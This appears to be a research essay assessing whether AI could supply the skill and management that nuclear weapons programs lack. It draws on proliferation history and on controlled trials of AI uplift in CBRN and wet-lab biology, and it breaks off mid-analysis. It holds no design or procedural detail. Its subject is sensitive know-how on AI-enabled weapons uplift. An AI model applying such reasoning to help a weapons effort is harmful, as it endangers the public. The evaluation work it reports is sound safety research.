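# Could AI Stand In for Skill and Management in Nuclear Weapons Programs?

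## What a nuclear weapons program needs besides information

A nuclear weapons program is a state's organized effort to build nuclear weapons, including the industry that makes the material for them. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and South Africa built a few and later gave them up. Other governments tried and stopped, some after decades of work. Much of the science has long been public, and smugglers have sold sensitive equipment and even blueprints, so analysts have repeatedly predicted that nuclear weapons would become easier to build. That prediction has been revived by large language models, which are AI systems trained on text and other data that answer questions, write code and, as agents, carry out tasks with tools. Whether they matter to a weapons program depends on what stopped the earlier programs.

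A shortage of information does not seem to be the main reason nuclear weapons projects fail or run late. Jacques Hymans notes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that even as nuclear hardware and knowledge spread around the world, at least half of the weapons projects that states launched after 1970 definitively failed, and the successful ones generally took far longer than expected.

### What a program has to assemble

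Most programs have the most trouble obtaining fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon requires. Enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, is an industrial task that dominates many programs. Much of the equipment that enrichment plants need is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and weapons uses, and governments often control its export.

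The plants also need skilled workers, and not only physicists. Some of these workers' knowledge is explicit, which means anyone can put it into words, numbers or drawings and copy it. The rest is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that nobody has fully written down and perhaps nobody can. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery gives riding a bicycle as an example and puts designing nuclear weapons in the same category.

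A nuclear weapons program also needs organizational capacity, which is an institution's ability to recruit skilled people, coordinate and check their work, and keep them on a long technical project. A state can have good scientists but little organizational capacity. Other requirements are money, leaders who remain committed to the program, and enough years to finish before outsiders expose or bomb it.

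Money is a poor predictor of which programs succeed. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and got no bomb. Average income per head at the start of each project, in constant 1990 dollars, was $3,773 in the states that built the bomb and $5,520 in those that failed (Hymans 2013, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*). Purchased equipment is not a much better predictor. Libya bought a full range of goods from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but inspectors later found much of the equipment in its original crates (Hymans 2012, *Botching the Bomb*).

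Libya lacked absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge or equipment, which depends on existing skills and institutions. Montgomery divides the spread of any technology into four stages: new users gain access to it, they put it into production, they rebuild their existing systems around it, and other states react. A purchase or a download completes only the first stage. He therefore expects AI, like 3-D printing, to have a small net effect on proliferation. However, he reasons from the history of centrifuges and similar technologies, and most of his discussion of AI is about detecting weapons programs. His essay gives a reason to be skeptical of large claims about AI, but it does not measure how much AI can help a program's engineers.

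### The slowdown and Hymans's explanation

Hymans's figures cover what he calls "dedicated" projects, those with a clear commitment to the bomb at the highest political level. He leaves out tentative exploration and diplomatic bluff. He counts a project as a success if it produced a first substantial nuclear explosion or, for Israel and Pakistan, if it reportedly produced usable weapons without a test. Of the seventeen projects he finds, seven began before 1970, and all of them succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, in about seventeen years on average. Six failed, and Iran's was undecided when he wrote.

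The seventeen-year figure deserves some caution because it is an average over three countries (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), and South Africa was relatively quick. The fall in the success rate, from seven out of seven to three out of nine decided cases, is harder to attribute to one unusual country.

Hymans attributes the fall to management. A bomb project depends on large numbers of educated people who think for themselves, cooperate and care about the outcome. They do this when they have ample resources, control their own work and feel that they are serving the nation. Whether they get those conditions depends on the state. Borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, Hymans contrasts "legal-rational" states, where rules and professional norms deter politicians from meddling in technical decisions, with neopatrimonial states, which run more on personal loyalty and patronage than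 on rules and professional offices. There, the ruler can easily overrule the engineers, and officials expect it. The more he wants the bomb, the more he interferes, and the slower the work goes.

China is Hymans's main example of success in an unlikely place. It was poor, isolated and ruled by Mao Zedong, yet it tested a nuclear device in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and shielded its experts from political campaigns. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent senior nuclear scientists to work on farms. Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would not have finished before then.

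Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraq and Libya through archives and interviews, also blames institutions, but for a different reason. Both countries had a personalist regime, a dictatorship in which one leader dominates decisions at the expense of formal institutions. Such leaders weaken the state to protect themselves. Saddam Hussein fragmented Iraq's state apparatus, while Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's, according to *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a summary of her work from CISAC, a Stanford research center. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) argues that a state weakened this way cannot plan, carry out or review a complicated technical project. She found that scientists mostly ran these programs without interference from the leader. The leaders knew little about how the work was going, and the scientists were selective about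 what they told them.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer both blame weak institutions, but for different failures. Hymans describes a ruler who interferes too much, while Braut-Hegghammer describes one who often cannot see what is happening in the program. An AI tool that gives a leader better information about his program might improve his oversight but also make his interference worse.

### Treaties, bombs, will and technology

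Other explanations for the slowdown involve factors outside the program or the leader's motives. The most obvious is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and the controls around it. These include export restrictions and safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Hymans answers that this system had little force until the 1990s, some twenty years after the slowdown began. Inspectors and Western intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's project until after the 1991 Gulf War. This is a good argument against treating the treaty as the whole cause, but a weaker one against the idea that controls pushed programs toward slow, secretive and unreliable suppliers even when nobody caught them. In The Diplomat's interview *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, he granted that export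 controls and inspections had made some difference in recent years.

Military force has a mixed record against nuclear weapons programs. Hymans accepts that Israel's 2007 air raid apparently set Syria's program back badly. But he thinks Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor turned Saddam's vague intentions into a dedicated weapons project and rallied the scientists to support it.

Some programs may also have failed because their governments never wanted the bomb enough. Hymans replies that leaders often lose interest because a program is going badly, and that France's project did well despite lukewarm support from above. Montgomery gives motivation more weight and places Brazil among the states that limited their pursuit because they had no clear reason to go further, while Hymans counts it as a dedicated project that failed. Without Brazil, Hymans's tally since 1970 would change from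 six failures in ten projects to five in nine. The slowdown would remain, but with so few cases, one judgment about a government's intentions can noticeably shift the tally.

R. Scott Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that better manufacturing tools and wider access to information should eventually put enrichment within reach of even developing countries, and that there is evidence this has already happened. If he is right, equipment controls hold back fewer states than their designers hoped, and organization and motive must explain more of the program failures.

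### What the reviewers disputed

The most useful criticism of Hymans's book appeared in an online forum, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). All the reviewers accepted that a slowdown had happened, but two of them, Matthew Fuhrmann and Gaurav Kampani, doubted that meddling rulers explain as much of it as Hymans believes.

Part of the dispute is about how to classify states. Hymans made a rough statistical check with an index of government capacity that runs from −1 to 2. Fuhrmann lists ten states in the data that score 0.5 or less, which he reads as a sign of neopatrimonial tendencies. Combining his list with the outcomes that Michael Chase gives in the same forum produces this picture:

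| Project began | Index score above 0.5 | Index score 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | Succeeded: United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Israel | Succeeded: China, India |
| Since 1970 | Succeeded: South Africa. Failed: South Korea | Succeeded: Pakistan, North Korea. Failed: Brazil, Iraq, Libya, Syria, Yugoslavia. Undecided in 2013: Iran |

States with low index scores fail more often. But both low scorers that started before 1970 succeeded, within about ten years, while only two of the seven decided cases among later low scorers succeeded, so something besides the score changed. Among high scorers, there are only two later cases, one a success and one a failure. There are too few countries to separate the effect of bad management from the effects of everything else that was different after 1970, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

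In his reply, Hymans calls the index "very crude", says he puts little weight on it, and describes measuring institutions as a bottleneck for the whole field. He would also change India's position on the index because he regards the country as having a strong professional bureaucracy inherited from British rule. He bases his argument mainly on detailed histories.

The histories are also open to dispute. Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union was neopatrimonial when it got the bomb and still ran the second most efficient project ever. Soviet leaders respected their physicists, which fits Hymans's claim about good management but not his claim about what produces it. Kampani argues that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and that they achieved little, while Mao's China succeeded despite more political interference. He also asks why Iraq managed to build missiles and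 chemical weapons under the same regime. He gives more weight to industry, technical manpower and the institutions that check scientific work. He writes that political leaders are generalists, and that secrecy cuts a nuclear program off from the bodies that would normally tell them which experts to believe.

Hymans answered that institutions make some outcomes more likely but do not determine them, and that China's party contained a faction that wanted orderly administration and at times restrained Mao. He welcomed Kampani's summary that neopatrimonialism is a necessary but insufficient condition for failure. Judging by the index scores, it cannot be strictly necessary, because South Korea failed without a low score. A looser version holds up, in which personal rule makes failure more likely but a capable manager or a protected scientific community can offset it.

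Fuhrmann's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the case studies are convincing evidence that management matters but weaker evidence of how much it matters compared with will, industry or outside pressure. Hymans agreed that this needed more research. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, likewise accepts that the narrative shows the value of good management, and notes that the book is meant to offer a far more ambitious general theory. Judging AI requires only the smaller claim that organization was a serious obstacle in several programs, though nobody in this debate could say what fraction of the delay it caused.

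Scholars also disagree about how much outside help benefits badly run programs, which bears directly on AI because an AI system is a kind of outside help. Hymans holds that well-run projects gain a lot from foreign assistance, while badly run ones gain much less and may even be worse off. Fuhrmann thinks Iraq, Libya and others would have had better chances if peaceful nuclear assistance had trained more of their people. Montgomery's account of the Khan network supports Hymans on the possibility of harm. He cites an estimate by Kemp that the centrifuge design Pakistan eventually used took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for programs that developed their own designs. Khan's plans were incomplete and lacked the original designers' reasons for their choices. An AI assistant that can explain its suggestions might be more useful than stolen drawings, but it might also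 lead a weak team into work that the team cannot check.

### Four jobs for AI

"Helping a weapons program" could mean several different things. It is useful to separate four jobs that an AI system might take on.

As a troubleshooter, AI would help people find out why something they built does not work. Montgomery notes that mistakes in complex technology are easy to make and hard to diagnose, so this help could matter to a program that already has equipment and staff. As a coach, AI would guide technicians through physical work they have not done before, though it is unclear how much tacit knowledge text, pictures and conversation can convey. As a project planner, AI would put tasks in order, track delays and compare reports with results. This role is the closest to the planning and review that Braut-Hegghammer found missing, but it would not help if the ruler ignored the plan or the staff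 gave false reports.

The most ambitious use of AI would be to replace a specialist the state does not have. Some programs were badly short of such people. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers moved to the West, including several key members of the country's original nuclear team, as Hymans recounts in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. An AI system would not emigrate, but one that only answers questions would replace part of an expert's work at best, because an expert in a laboratory also notices when a result looks wrong, trains juniors and argues with the boss.

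An assessment of each job should estimate uplift, which is what a person or group achieves with AI beyond what they would achieve with other available resources, such as textbooks, search engines, foreign consultants and colleagues. A model that explains reactor physics well gives little uplift to a state that already employs reactor physicists.

In economics, a substitute replaces a missing skill, while a complement makes an existing skill more productive. A coding assistant is a substitute on a team with no programmer and a complement on a team of good ones. If AI is mostly a substitute, the programs with the largest gaps in skill have the most to gain. If it is mostly a complement, it favors programs that were already competent and does little to help the weakest.

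The effect of AI assistance depends on the program's binding constraint, the shortage that currently limits its progress. Relieving any other shortage changes little. Faster calculations, for example, do not speed up a program that is waiting for fissile material. The binding constraint can also change. Once a program solves its material problem, a shortage of machinists or poor management may become the constraint, and help that was useless a year earlier may become valuable.

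### How much time a speed-up saves

A simple formula puts rough numbers on this. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. Suppose a project consists of tasks that follow one another. Then

new duration ÷ old duration = (share of task 1 ÷ speed-up of task 1) + (share of task 2 ÷ speed-up of task 2) + …

Each task's share is the fraction of the old duration that it took, and the shares add up to 1. A task that AI does not affect has a speed-up of 1.

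If a program spends 20% of its time on calculation and AI makes calculation ten times faster, the other 80% is unchanged and the project takes 0.80 + 0.20 ÷ 10 = 0.82 of its original time, a saving of 18%. A seventeen-year project, the average for Hymans's later successes, would take about fourteen years. Even instant calculation would save only 20%, while doubling the speed of a task that fills half the schedule would save 25%. These shares are invented for illustration, but in real projects too, a large speedup in a small task can save less time than a modest speedup in a large one. In many programs, the large task is producing fissile material.

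The speed-up can also be less than 1, meaning that AI slows down the task and the project. This happens if bad advice sends a team down a wrong path, or if checking the AI's output takes longer than doing the work without it.

The formula has two weaknesses, one that overstates how useful AI would be and one that understates it. It overstates AI's usefulness by assuming that tasks come one after another, when in real programs they overlap. If a plant takes eight years to build and designers finish their work alongside it in five, instant design saves no time, although adding up everyone's working hours would suggest a large saving.

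The formula's other weakness is that it can make AI look less useful than it is. It requires knowing how long a task took before AI, but some programs never managed to complete certain tasks. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Libyan scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s with no results. A speed-up factor cannot describe a change from never finishing to finishing in fifteen years. If AI allowed a program to complete a step it had never been able to complete, the 18% in the example would badly understate the effect, provided that the program could also complete every other step it had been failing at.

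## What written knowledge could and could not do

A stalled weapons program may lack information its staff could have looked up, or knowledge that nobody wrote down. A model trained on text has no obvious way to supply unwritten knowledge. Two American episodes, one from the 1960s and one from the 2000s, illustrate the difference.

### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, one of two US laboratories that design nuclear weapons, began a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment. US intelligence analysts had long wondered which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France did in 1960, they worried about an unspecified "Nth" country. Livermore wanted to find out whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources, according to a project document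 quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

The National Security Archive (2025), a group that obtains and publishes declassified records, compiled the fullest public account. Livermore started with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that the physicists would learn from facial expressions whether they were on the right track.

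Livermore had planned for the work to take one year, but it took about three years part-time, or roughly three person-years in all. Dobson and Selden finished the design in late 1966 and learned whether it would have worked only after briefing officials around the country. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

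Outsiders cannot check this verdict because the Department of Energy has blacked out the report's main conclusions. The report also includes a critique by two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, but the Nuclear Museum notes that heavy redaction has left their objections unclear. The physicists had chosen the harder of two approaches, partly because they found it more interesting, and in one comment that survives, the reviewers pointed out that a real government might prefer quick results.

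The participants were also not typical. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and, when asked, suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. Knowing that a bomb was possible gave them a big advantage over the wartime designers, but they still saw no credible way to design a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, without testing.

The physicists' report apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to work from, but no one built anything from it. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, factories and fissile material. An appendix estimated that a plant for the material would cost about $60 million at the time, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. No one tested whether a poor or badly governed country could recruit those people and keep the plant working.

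A language model would presumably have sped up the physicists' reading and calculations, but that would do little for a state still waiting for fissile material. It would be more useful to a state that could not find three physicists of that quality.

Frank himself told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that transferring knowledge and understanding is much harder.

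### Fogbank

The United States later had trouble with its own knowledge. Fogbank is a material used in some American warheads, and its composition and purpose are classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. But the government had decided in the early 1990s to stop production and dismantle the plant.

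*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that problems with Fogbank cost $69 million and delayed the program by at least a year. That overrun was around 3% of the roughly $2.1 billion that the NNSA estimated it spent on refurbishing all its warheads from 2003 to 2008.

GAO and the NNSA disagreed about the cause. GAO said the agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank, because staff in the 1980s had written little down and nearly all the experts had left. In a list of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA said it had never lost the recipe, but conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had made it harder to rebuild production from scratch.

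These accounts differ less than they seem to. GAO reported that the NNSA had recognized early that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank, and had ranked this among the program's highest risks. Even if the NNSA still had the recipe, the recipe alone was not enough to make the material.

Lost expertise only partly explains the trouble with Fogbank, because the NNSA had a sensible plan for dealing with the loss and did not follow it. It opened the new plant about a year late, partly because the warhead's program manager had no authority over the construction schedule. It did not use an existing pilot plant for practice as planned, and it waited until a late stage to develop a substitute material. GAO thought the agency might have avoided the delay and extra cost if it had carried out its plan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argued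 that GAO had documented mismanagement and not a lack of technical expertise. That is hard to reconcile with GAO's statement that the expertise was missing, but it is a fair warning against blaming Fogbank's problems entirely on forgotten know-how.

The NNSA recovered fairly quickly. It dates the production problems to fiscal year 2007 and says it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. It had help from laboratories across the US nuclear complex and from private companies, help that few new nuclear programs could get.

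AI might have helped the NNSA's engineers work out what was going wrong, but it could not have read records that nobody kept. It would have helped less with project planning, because the agency already knew Fogbank was a major risk, and a better forecast would not have given the program manager authority over the builders.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

The best-known case for Frank's view comes from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, in an essay on disarmament reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argued that the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented holds for explicit knowledge, which survives in libraries, but not for tacit knowledge, which dies with the people who have it unless they pass it on. If nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for two generations, later engineers would have to reinvent them. *Irreversibility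 and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge in its account of how to make disarmament hard to reverse. A state that has never built a nuclear weapon starts out without the skills that a disarmed state would eventually lose.

Some of the evidence comes from the first nuclear weapons program. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff was about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to do more of the work on materials there, but most of it came from practical problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. Livermore's experiment suggests that Oppenheimer's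 guess about the theory was reasonable, at least with another twenty years of published science to draw on, but he had badly underestimated the work of turning a theory into a working bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said they still relied on judgment to know when to trust the results. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured explosive power came within 25% of it. One designer had tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook and given up. New designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Interviewees estimated that the country had between fifty and about seventy good designers in the late 1980s. Factory specifications also had gaps that no document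 covered completely, and production workers learned to fill them.

Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that only experienced designers can judge a weapon supports their side. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the role of tacit knowledge was not denied by the minority who favored a ban or by the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error. A country making its first, cruder weapon may need less of this judgment.

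### Programs that had to start again

If documents were enough, programs that received another country's designs should have moved quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the early programs do not show this:

| Program | Known help with weapon design from an earlier program | Approximate time to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 3 years |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description, supplied by a spy | 4 years |
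| Britain | More than twenty scientists who had been at Los Alamos | 5 years |
| France | None known | 5 years |
| China | Very little | 9 years |

The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the American bomb. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow a thorough account of it, but the head of the Soviet design team later recalled that his people still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He had asked for 70 people, which one official thought too many, and needed many times that number. The British had something closer to know-how, because their Los Alamos veterans wrote a working manual from memory. Britain expected to need a research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, and its designers had given up on an exact copy and developed their own design.

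Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still took several years to master part of it. The most striking case is Livermore, which opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents. Its first two nuclear tests, in 1953, failed badly, and it had no success until 1955. However, its staff had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so the failures partly reflect ambition. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the other countries' first tests all seem to have worked.

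The table is weaker evidence than it looks because every country in it also had to produce fissile material, and nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Britain had former Los Alamos weapon designers, while France had none that historians know of. If missing know-how had determined how long the programs took, Britain should have needed much less time than France, but both took about five years. The comparison is rough, since France started later and could learn from more published work, but it suggests that material and industry mattered at least as much as inherited skill.

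MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their own argument. Newcomers know that the task is possible, and they can pick up relevant skills from civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work. In a newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the researchers did not rule out that someone willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device reasonably quickly. They thought South Africa had done this to some extent.

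### How strong a barrier is it?

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, treats tacit knowledge as something people exchange within a community rather than a private stock of secrets that each expert carries. When a colleague asks at the workbench, a specialist may explain something they would never think to put in a manual. This fits what the designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi. Younger designers took their results to senior ones, and no design went into production without extensive review. If Sims is right, a new program would be short of colleagues as well as skills, and hiring one foreign expert would bring only part of what the expert's old laboratory could do.

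In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, Michael Aaron Dennis accepts most of MacKenzie and Spinardi's history but thinks missing know-how delays a program more than it blocks one. He expects a program without the right know-how to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but it probably will not stop. He calls missing know-how a "show slower" and values it because it gives other governments time to act.

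He also stresses that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit forever. When biologists first used PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines, and a laboratory today needs only someone trained to use one. A program that can buy standard equipment therefore has less to rediscover than its predecessors, but it still needs people who can run the equipment and tell when something has gone wrong.

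States have rarely hired foreigners to fill the gap. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful programs almost always relied on their own citizens, though many of the first generation had trained in foreign laboratories. The mass departure of Soviet weapons scientists to hostile states, which Western governments feared in the 1990s, never happened. Carrigan also describes how engineers in Iran's enrichment program had the materials and plenty of written information, yet their machines kept failing because of a small detail of workshop practice. They found the cause by trial and error, losing some machines and probably weeks of work.

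Iran's experience fits Kemp's position better than the idea that know-how is a lasting barrier. Kemp argues that modest engineering teams have repeatedly mastered enrichment, the part of a program that MacKenzie and Spinardi examined least. His two-year average for programs that designed their own centrifuges is hard to explain if outsiders cannot acquire the skill.

Kemp's evidence does not refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, though. Engineers who design their own machine learn the reasons behind its design, which Khan's plans left out. Written plans can therefore be a poor way to transfer a skill even if a good team could develop it fairly quickly for itself. But it is unclear how good the team must be, because an average over programs that completed a design leaves out those that never did, such as Libya's in the 1980s. Kemp gives strong reason to doubt that enrichment requires a large or brilliant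 team, but weaker reason to think that any team will do.

### Gaps in the training data

This history supports an argument against expecting much from AI. Language models learn from recorded material, and weapons workers have left much of what they know unrecorded. A model will therefore lack that knowledge, however capable it is in other ways.

MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly remarked in passing that tacit knowledge was a major barrier to putting human expertise into intelligent machines. At the time, engineers often built such machines by asking experts to state their rules. Current models learn from examples instead, so they can pick up skills that nobody has spelled out. Most fluent English speakers cannot explain the rules they follow, but a model can learn to write good English from the enormous number of sentences they have written. The same should hold for any skill that leaves enough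 traces in the training data.

Most records of weapons work are secret. A state could overcome that secrecy by stealing the files or by training a model on its own records. The established weapons laboratories, which already use AI, are in a much better position than a newcomer, but even they cannot train a model on notes that nobody took, as the dispute over Fogbank illustrates.

The argument is weaker for ordinary engineering. The early programs had more trouble with casting, machining, chemistry and electronics than with nuclear physics. Civilian industries have since written a great deal about these subjects and built some of the old skills into equipment. A model trained on that literature may supply knowledge that wartime engineers had to discover. It will be least useful for tasks that are peculiar to weapons and that few people have ever done.

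A gap in the training data also matters less if AI can help people rediscover what is missing. Every later program in MacKenzie and Spinardi's history had to recover skills through its own experiments. An AI system could help with this work by suggesting causes for a failure, proposing the next experiment and comparing the result with earlier ones. It could also keep the detailed records that, according to GAO, the makers of Fogbank did not keep.

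How much time this saves depends on what the AI improves. Suppose a team needs 20 attempts to get a component right, and each attempt takes 14 days to build and run and 4 days to analyze. The work takes 20 × (14 + 4) = 360 days. If AI makes the analysis instant, the work still takes 280 days, a saving of 22%. If AI instead suggests better experiments, so that the team needs only 10 attempts with analysis time unchanged, the work takes 180 days, a saving of half. These numbers are invented, but wherever building and running take up most of each attempt, AI should help mainly by choosing experiments well. In this example, each bad suggestion would add 18 days.

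Choosing well requires information from the workshop. In Iran's case, the cause was a habit that nobody would have thought to put in a report. An AI system with only the reports would have missed it unless it asked about everyday routines and someone answered accurately. Cameras and sensors might help if the program installed them in the right places.

Some experiments also have ambiguous results. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a nuclear test mostly shows the combined result of everything that happened, so several explanations can fit it. AI can produce more explanations, but it cannot choose among them without more data, and a program that wants to stay hidden will not get that data from nuclear tests.

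The teams that stand to gain most from AI are those like Livermore in 1953, which had capable people, working equipment and good documents but no experience of the task. Such teams can carry out a suggested experiment and notice when the result is odd. A team that can't do this would first need AI to teach it how, and the closest evidence on whether AI can do so comes from trials in other fields.

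## Trials of AI coaching for people without hands-on skill

A controlled trial is the most direct way to find out whether AI can teach hands-on skill. Researchers give one group of beginners an AI system and a similar group only the internet, assign both the same physical work, and count how many people in each group succeed. Such a trial of nuclear weapons work would be hard to run in public because governments control the materials and keep the special skills secret.

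*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) describes a trial at Amazon that included a nuclear scenario. In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans with or without an unreleased AI model, and specialists graded the plans. In the nuclear scenario, the model gave no material uplift over ordinary internet tools. But that scenario involved smuggling and didn't require participants to make anything, so the result provides little evidence about whether AI can teach hands-on skill.

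The most informative trials with real equipment come from biology. Like many jobs in a weapons program, laboratory biology involves unfamiliar machines, careful handling and long procedures in which an early mistake ruins the later steps, though a weapons program also needs a factory.

### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest of these trials in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

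Participants worked alone on five tasks. Three of these (growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a low-risk virus) made up the core workflow, which represents the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment. They could try as often as time allowed. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, so refusals probably explain little of the result. The scorers did not know who had used AI.

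Only nine people finished the core workflow, four with AI and five without. The rates for the separate tasks come from Active Site's own summary:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
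| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

A gap of one person means very little. The AI group's success rate on the core workflow was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore about as consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chances by three quarters as with AI more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, around 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it does not show that AI was useless.

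Many specialists had expected a large benefit from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a companion survey in which experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. They overestimated both how well beginners would do without AI and how much AI would help.

The more detailed measurements are more favorable to AI. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group got that far. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes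 it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. The results for the 21 steps are also not independent, because a group that gets more people started on a task will tend to stay ahead for the rest of it. Still, AI most likely helped somewhat, mainly by getting people past the early obstacles.

AI's advantage was largest in growing cells, which advisers had thought would be hard to learn without a mentor because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Beginners without AI also did much better at it than expected. AI gave no advantage in assembling DNA, which includes a good deal of desk work. Under a simple version of the tacit knowledge argument, AI should have helped more with assembling DNA than with growing cells.

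Participants probably learned some of the hands-on skills from videos. Those in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The group with AI became somewhat less confident in it between the second week and the eighth, while the group without AI became more confident that it would have helped.

A few people also seem to have been much better than the rest. Between 5% and 7% of each group succeeded at growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about 2% or 3% would have managed even those two. The numbers are tiny and some of the pattern comes from people who dropped out, but the results suggest that choosing the right trainees, which a state can do, may matter as much as giving them AI.

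### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The beginners in the trial may have failed because they lacked hands-on skill or because the AI gave them wrong answers. Better models should help if the problem was wrong answers, but might not help much if it was a lack of hands-on skill.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague looked for the answer in the participants' chats and notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, a computational step that a good model should get right. According to the original paper, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed in the hands-on lab work.

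The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful, so 41% is probably too high an estimate of what everyone could have done with good advice.

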